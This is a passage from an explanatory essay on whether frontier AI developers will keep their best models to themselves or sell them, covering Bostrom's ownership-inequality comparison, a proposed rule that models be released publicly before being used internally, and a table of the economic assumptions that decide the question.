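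Bostrom compares this with a project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if they shared the project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly lower but still extremely unequal.

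This comparison works better for profits than for power. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others carry a thousand, and the latter might go to founders. Shareholders also receive dividends rather than the model, so a company with millions of owners could still keep its model to itself. In one version of the plan, governments would help a single company gain a big lead and let it buy its competitors. That would remove the rivals who give a developer its strongest reason to sell. Bostrom doesn't choose between this version and one with several companies, which he thinks is closer to the present arrangement.

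**Release before internal use.** Amodei has suggested a law requiring developers to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to build a better one. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days of that time. A developer could no longer speed up its research with a model it refused to sell. The rule would have to cover every serious competitor, since 90 days is longer than the usual gap between the leading companies. Patel would let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so outsiders would see what the model could do, but rivals would not get the help that matters most in a race.

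### The assumptions that decide the matter

People who expect hoarding and people who expect spread mostly disagree about a few facts, some of which we can already observe.

| Question | Hoarding is more likely if | Spread is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| How many businesses can one developer run? | AI supplies managers as well as staff, and governments allow the expansion | Permits, factories and customers' trust remain the limit |
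| How much does AI speed up AI research? | The gain is large and only the owner gets it | The gain is small, or methods leak within months |
| How close are the rivals? | One developer is far ahead, or the same restriction binds them all | At least one has an equivalent model and wants to sell it |
| How much do customers learn from a model's answers? | They can train a close competitor | The developer can detect and block distillation |
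| Who pays for training? | A state, or investors who will wait | Customers |

The answers depend on one another. A large enough gain in research speed could turn a lead of weeks into one that no rival could close, and a developer that far ahead would no longer fear a rival selling an equivalent model. It could also earn money from older models while it built up its own businesses. But a developer visibly pulling away would give governments more reason to step in, and its rivals more reason to steal its methods or hire its staff. In late 2026 the leading developers were still close together and depended on customers, so how long they keep selling their best models may depend mainly on whether AI research speeds up for all of them or for only one.
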